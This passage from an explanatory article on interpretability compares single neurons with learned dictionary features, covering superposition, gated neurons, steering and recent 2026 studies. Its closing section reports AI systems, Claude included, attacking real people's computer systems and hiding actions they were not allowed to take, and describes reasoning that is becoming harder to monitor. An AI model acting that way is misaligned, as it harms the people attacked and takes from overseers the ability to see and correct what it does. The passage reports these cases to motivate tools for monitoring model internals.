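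Other evidence favours the partial-map reading, at least for the larger structures. The features that recur across seeds carry most of the information and largely disappear when the network is random. The weekday plane found by a dictionary also worked better at a different layer than a plane fitted using the correct answers. The artefact reading is stronger for the exact boundaries of a feature. Absorption left a gap in a feature at "short" that the model itself does not have, and the dictionary's size determines whether San Francisco gets one feature or eleven. Claude 3 Sonnet very probably represents the Golden Gate Bridge in some reusable form, but feature 31,164,353 need not match that form exactly.

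## Single neurons as the units instead of learned features

A model's own weights define its neurons, so everyone who studies the model finds the same ones, and nobody has to train a second network to find them. Learned features can differ between two dictionaries trained on the same model. In 2017, seven years before the Golden Gate Bridge feature, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit that tracked whether a product review was favourable, an early example of a concept that researchers could both read and edit.

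In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described a single unit that tracked sentiment. They had trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. The network was recurrent, an older design than the transformer, and carried a list of 4,096 numbers, one per unit, forward from each character to the next. The researchers found the sentiment unit when they trained a classifier to recognise sentiment from those numbers. This unit alone could sort film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096.

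Fixing the unit at a high or low value while the network wrote reviews changed their tone to match. The unit therefore both tracked a concept and controlled it, much as the bridge feature did later. Tone may be an unusually easy case, though, because the network was trained only on reviews, and few things help more in predicting the next word of a review than whether the customer is pleased.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

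Most neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary of the 2023 paper by Bricken and colleagues, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The best-known example is a neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

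Automatic labels can hide the fact that a neuron responds to unrelated text. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron labeled "mathematical limits and infinity". The passages that activate it most include a formula with a limit, but also mention a restaurant called Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles and someone named Simpson who ended up on a no-fly list. The *DUNE* method splits such neurons into subunits with narrower labels, such as sports statistics or copyright notices.

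Most neurons scored poorly in early tests of interpretability. Bricken and colleagues rated neurons from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. There were exceptions. For example, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons, and found single neurons that were highly relevant to a particular property of the text.

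Superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, offered an explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders offered a way to separate the features. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that neurons respond this way from superposition as an explanation for it. The argument of late 2026 is about both the observation and the explanation.

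### Features against neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

A dictionary would be pointless if its features were just copies of neurons. Templeton and colleagues tested this by correlating each feature in a random sample from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the layers before the middle one. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The researchers also inspected some of the best matches by eye and saw almost no resemblance in meaning between the features and the neurons.

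They also compared how easy neurons and features were to interpret. In a random sample of 50 of each, the neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 neurons and 100 features and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

The early critic who questioned the bridge feature's label also questioned this comparison in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*. The critic called the correlations "remarkably high" and was confused by the team's conclusion that most features have no strongly correlated neuron. A commenter mostly accepted the comparison but was also surprised that 18% of the features had a correlation above 0.3. If the sample was representative, that is more than 180,000 features.

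The critic is right that a correlation of 0.3 is too high to be a coincidence. Over a million tokens, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.001, and the highest correlation among a million unrelated neurons would be only about 0.005 (somewhat more for features active on very few tokens). But 0.3 is far too low for the neuron and the feature to be the same thing. Suppose a feature is active on all French text, which makes up 1% of tokens, and a neuron is active on all foreign-language text, which makes up 10%. Their correlation is 0.30, although nine tenths of the text that activates the neuron isn't French.

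So the result rules out most one-to-one matches, but it does not show that neurons are meaningless. The interpretability ratings are more direct evidence on that question, but the raters judged neurons by the text that activates them, which is the wrong basis according to the newer work.

### What a gated neuron adds

Most recent models have replaced the simple neurons of the original transformer with gated ones, usually a kind called SwiGLU. Such a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, a gate reading and an input reading, and multiplies them after passing the gate reading through a function called SiLU:

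activation = SiLU(gate reading) × (input reading)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes negative ones to between 0 and −0.28. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed output vector w to the residual stream. Suppose w is (1, −0.5):

| Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | (5.7, −2.9) |
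| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | (−5.7, 2.9) |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | (−0.28, 0.14) |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | (0.28, −0.14) |

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out that these four sign combinations can have quite different functions, so a researcher who looks only at positive activations will miss part of what a neuron does.

Whatever the text, this neuron can only add or subtract some amount of the same vector, so it resembles a steering vector that the model applies to itself. A neuron can therefore be active in many unrelated contexts and still have a single function, if the same vector is useful in all of them.

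### "Neural networks are already clean"

The case for returning to neurons reached a wide audience in October 2026 with Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata had helped make the original case against neurons. He co-authored the 2020 article on InceptionV1 that introduced the idea of superposition, and he started the OpenAI project that could explain only 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons. He now writes that the field, himself included, misread the evidence.

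Cammarata attributes most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

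Cammarata gives a similar account of the neuron for cats and cars. According to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, he traced the neuron's connections and concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1 to its architecture. He trained a more modern network of about the same size on the same data and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated features into the same ones. To test this, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. The retrained layer had neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops,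 instead of neurons that each detected curves at a particular angle.

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that these shares depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations. They therefore can't be compared with the 1.7% from 2023, which came from a different model, different tools and a different standard.

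A generous interpreter can find a theme in almost any set of examples, so a better test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts new ones. DeepTech describes such a test on 200 random neurons. AI agents used each description to write texts that should activate the neuron and texts of similar meaning that should not. Where the test could be scored, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. This is good evidence that the descriptions are more than after-the-fact interpretations, although a description can pass while missing another of the neuron's functions.

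### Which activations the model needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay in November with a fuller study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many small blocks and runs only a few of them on each token.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations to zero in every run raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. By this measure, the model's predictions depend mostly on the remaining 7.8%. Descriptions of neurons tend to be accurate for these stronger activations.

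Tigges and colleagues then examined how each neuron is used by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones respond to it. They grouped uses with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and argue only that the number of modes is small enough to describe.

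AI agents wrote the descriptions by running experiments on each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easier than the one with texts of similar meaning, because random text is rarely about the topic described, such as Colorado. In another test, the agents wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

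In the most demanding test, the researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values that a model predicted from the description. On average, the predicted values repaired 73% as much damage as restoring the real activations would have. A description that merely sounded plausible would not have done this, because the later layers had to be able to use the predicted values.

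### One neuron for two Johns

Shone and Dunlap (2026) addressed the older objections in two posts on November 23. Jasmine Shone did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they interpret a neuron mainly by its output vector, using the J-lens to list the words that the vector tends to make a model say.

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct pushes the model towards saying "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by the topics of these prompts alone, the neuron would look polysemantic. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) published descriptions of every neuron in this model, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Its description of when this neuron is active does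 not mention John. The neuron promotes "John" only when its activation is negative, so looking up the words favoured by its output vector w, instead of −w, would also miss the connection.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. They might also have missed some second concepts, because the J-lens names only concepts that have a token.

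The second objection was that a direction's meaning might change from layer to layer, so knowing what a neuron adds at layer 10 would tell us little about how layer 20 uses it. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The same vector can still have different effects in different places, as the "France" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

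Their third finding is that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. If each fact were stored in one neuron, switching off that neuron should have been enough. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the model seems to recall it along several paths, each of which a person can interpret. These multiple paths help explain why ROME could change a fact at almost any layer. They also make a fact harder to remove, because switching off one path leaves the others.

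### Steering with a single neuron

A neuron's output vector is a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can use it to steer a model without any training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens words. Steering with the chosen neurons' vectors worked about as well as methods that need training.

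This is much better than dictionary features did in AxBench. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because Shone and Dunlap could consider a neuron's effect on the model's output when choosing it, as Arad and colleagues did for dictionary features.

The neurons were less impressive as detectors. They generally identified harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits the earlier results in which linear probes beat detectors built from a few dictionary features.

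Neurons have a practical advantage when someone trains a model further, because the model keeps the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap could therefore compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model and look for the changes behind a new behaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. It also suggested that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

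The *Neuron Persona Library* applies the Golden Gate Bridge steering experiment to single neurons instead of learned features. It steered Qwen3-8B with each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons, once adding and once subtracting a multiple of the neuron's output vector in the residual stream, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, steering with one neuron in layer 7 made it answer that it was a smallpox virus.

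They first tried a push 1.25 times as long as a typical activation at that layer, and used a weaker one if the reply was incoherent. Pushes of this size are comparable to the large ones in other steering experiments, so the replies are weak evidence of what the neurons do at normal strengths. The results were fairly stable. When they retested 580 clear personas under slightly different computing conditions, 536 reappeared. But all the personas come from one question, and a model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did all the labelling. Running the same test with random directions would show how many of the personas depend on the neuron rather than on the length of the push.

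### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The 2020 article showed a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as if stored there for later neurons to recover. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no second published example that fits this pattern.

This weakens the original evidence, but theory and the small networks trained by Elhage and colleagues also support superposition. DeepTech's article cautions that the new results do not overturn the hypothesis. Contrary evidence also comes from AlexNet, an early image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that the directions along which AlexNet's activations vary most give more complete and easily understood explanations than single neurons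 do. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so its architecture may also explain this result.

The two sides may partly be describing different places in the model. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers, and each neuron adds its own vector to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. That makes 48 vectors per dimension. Even if every neuron had only one meaning, at most 768 of these vectors could all be perpendicular to one another.

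Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends this combination for well-trained networks that are close to full capacity. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where many more things compete for space, but not in the neurons. She argues that if both were crowded, interference would cause too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into components and found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. This evidence is weaker than her other points because the number of components may depend on the method, as the number of features does for dictionaries.

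If Linsefors is right, the change since 2023 is smaller than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. Researchers could read the neurons directly, but they would still need something like a dictionary or the J-lens to read the residual stream. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a direction in the residual stream, so it would not be an artefact even if individual neurons are interpretable.

### Can we ignore the weak activations?

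The figures for clean neurons mostly describe strong activations, and Cammarata's examples become less specific at lower strengths. A neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people around Trump. He regards these as reasonable extensions of what each neuron represents. The bridge feature also became less specific at lower strengths.

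Many weakly active neurons can matter together if their output vectors point the same way. Suppose 1,000 neurons each have an output vector of length 1, and 922 have an activation of 0.1 while 78 have an activation of 3. If all the vectors are perpendicular, the weak neurons together add a vector of length about 3, and the strong ones add a vector of length about 26. If all the vectors are parallel, the lengths are 92 and 234, and ignoring the weak neurons would lose over a quarter of the total.

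The experiment by Tigges and colleagues suggests that real models are nearer the first case, because the loss rose by only 2.9%. But loss improves slowly as models grow, so a model's loss may be only a few percent lower than that of a noticeably smaller one. The 2.9% is also an average over ordinary text, which can hide a large effect on rare or difficult tasks. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning by bringing back activations for which the gate and input readings are both negative. SiLU makes these activations small, as in the last row of the table above, so strength alone doesn't reliably show which activations matter to a model's performance.

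### Does one concept need many neurons?

A neuron can have a clear meaning without being the model's whole representation of a concept. If eleven independent neurons contribute equally to a concept, each has a correlation of only 0.30 with their sum, the threshold Templeton and colleagues used. Many of the Sonnet features with no close match among the neurons could be combinations of this kind.

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) identifies small groups of neurons that are active together and treats each group as one feature. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, steering with these groups worked better than steering with dictionary features or with the difference between average activations. Related concepts used some of the same neurons, so individual neurons seem to act as shared parts of concepts rather than as complete concepts.

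The results on facts support the same conclusion, as does the path from Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B, which runs through groups of neurons rather than a single neuron for Texas. Neurons can still be meaningful units of computation, as Goodfire claims, but a catalogue of neurons would not be a catalogue of concepts. To repeat the Golden Gate Bridge experiment with neurons, researchers would first have to find which ones a model combines to represent the bridge, and grouping neurons involves some of the same choices that make feature dictionaries differ.

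### Anthropic changes its priorities

During this argument, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had found the bridge feature, was changing its priorities. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

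Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. The team also wants to catch such behaviour during training and predict how training will shape later models.

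He also expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better tools for inspecting activations directly.

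The team will continue some basic science, including work on how models generalise from their training and how to describe their cognition at different levels of abstraction. A monitor for one kind of misbehaviour needs only a few internal quantities that reliably track the behaviour, not a complete list of the model's features or neurons. A probe, a neuron or a J-lens direction could each provide one of these quantities.
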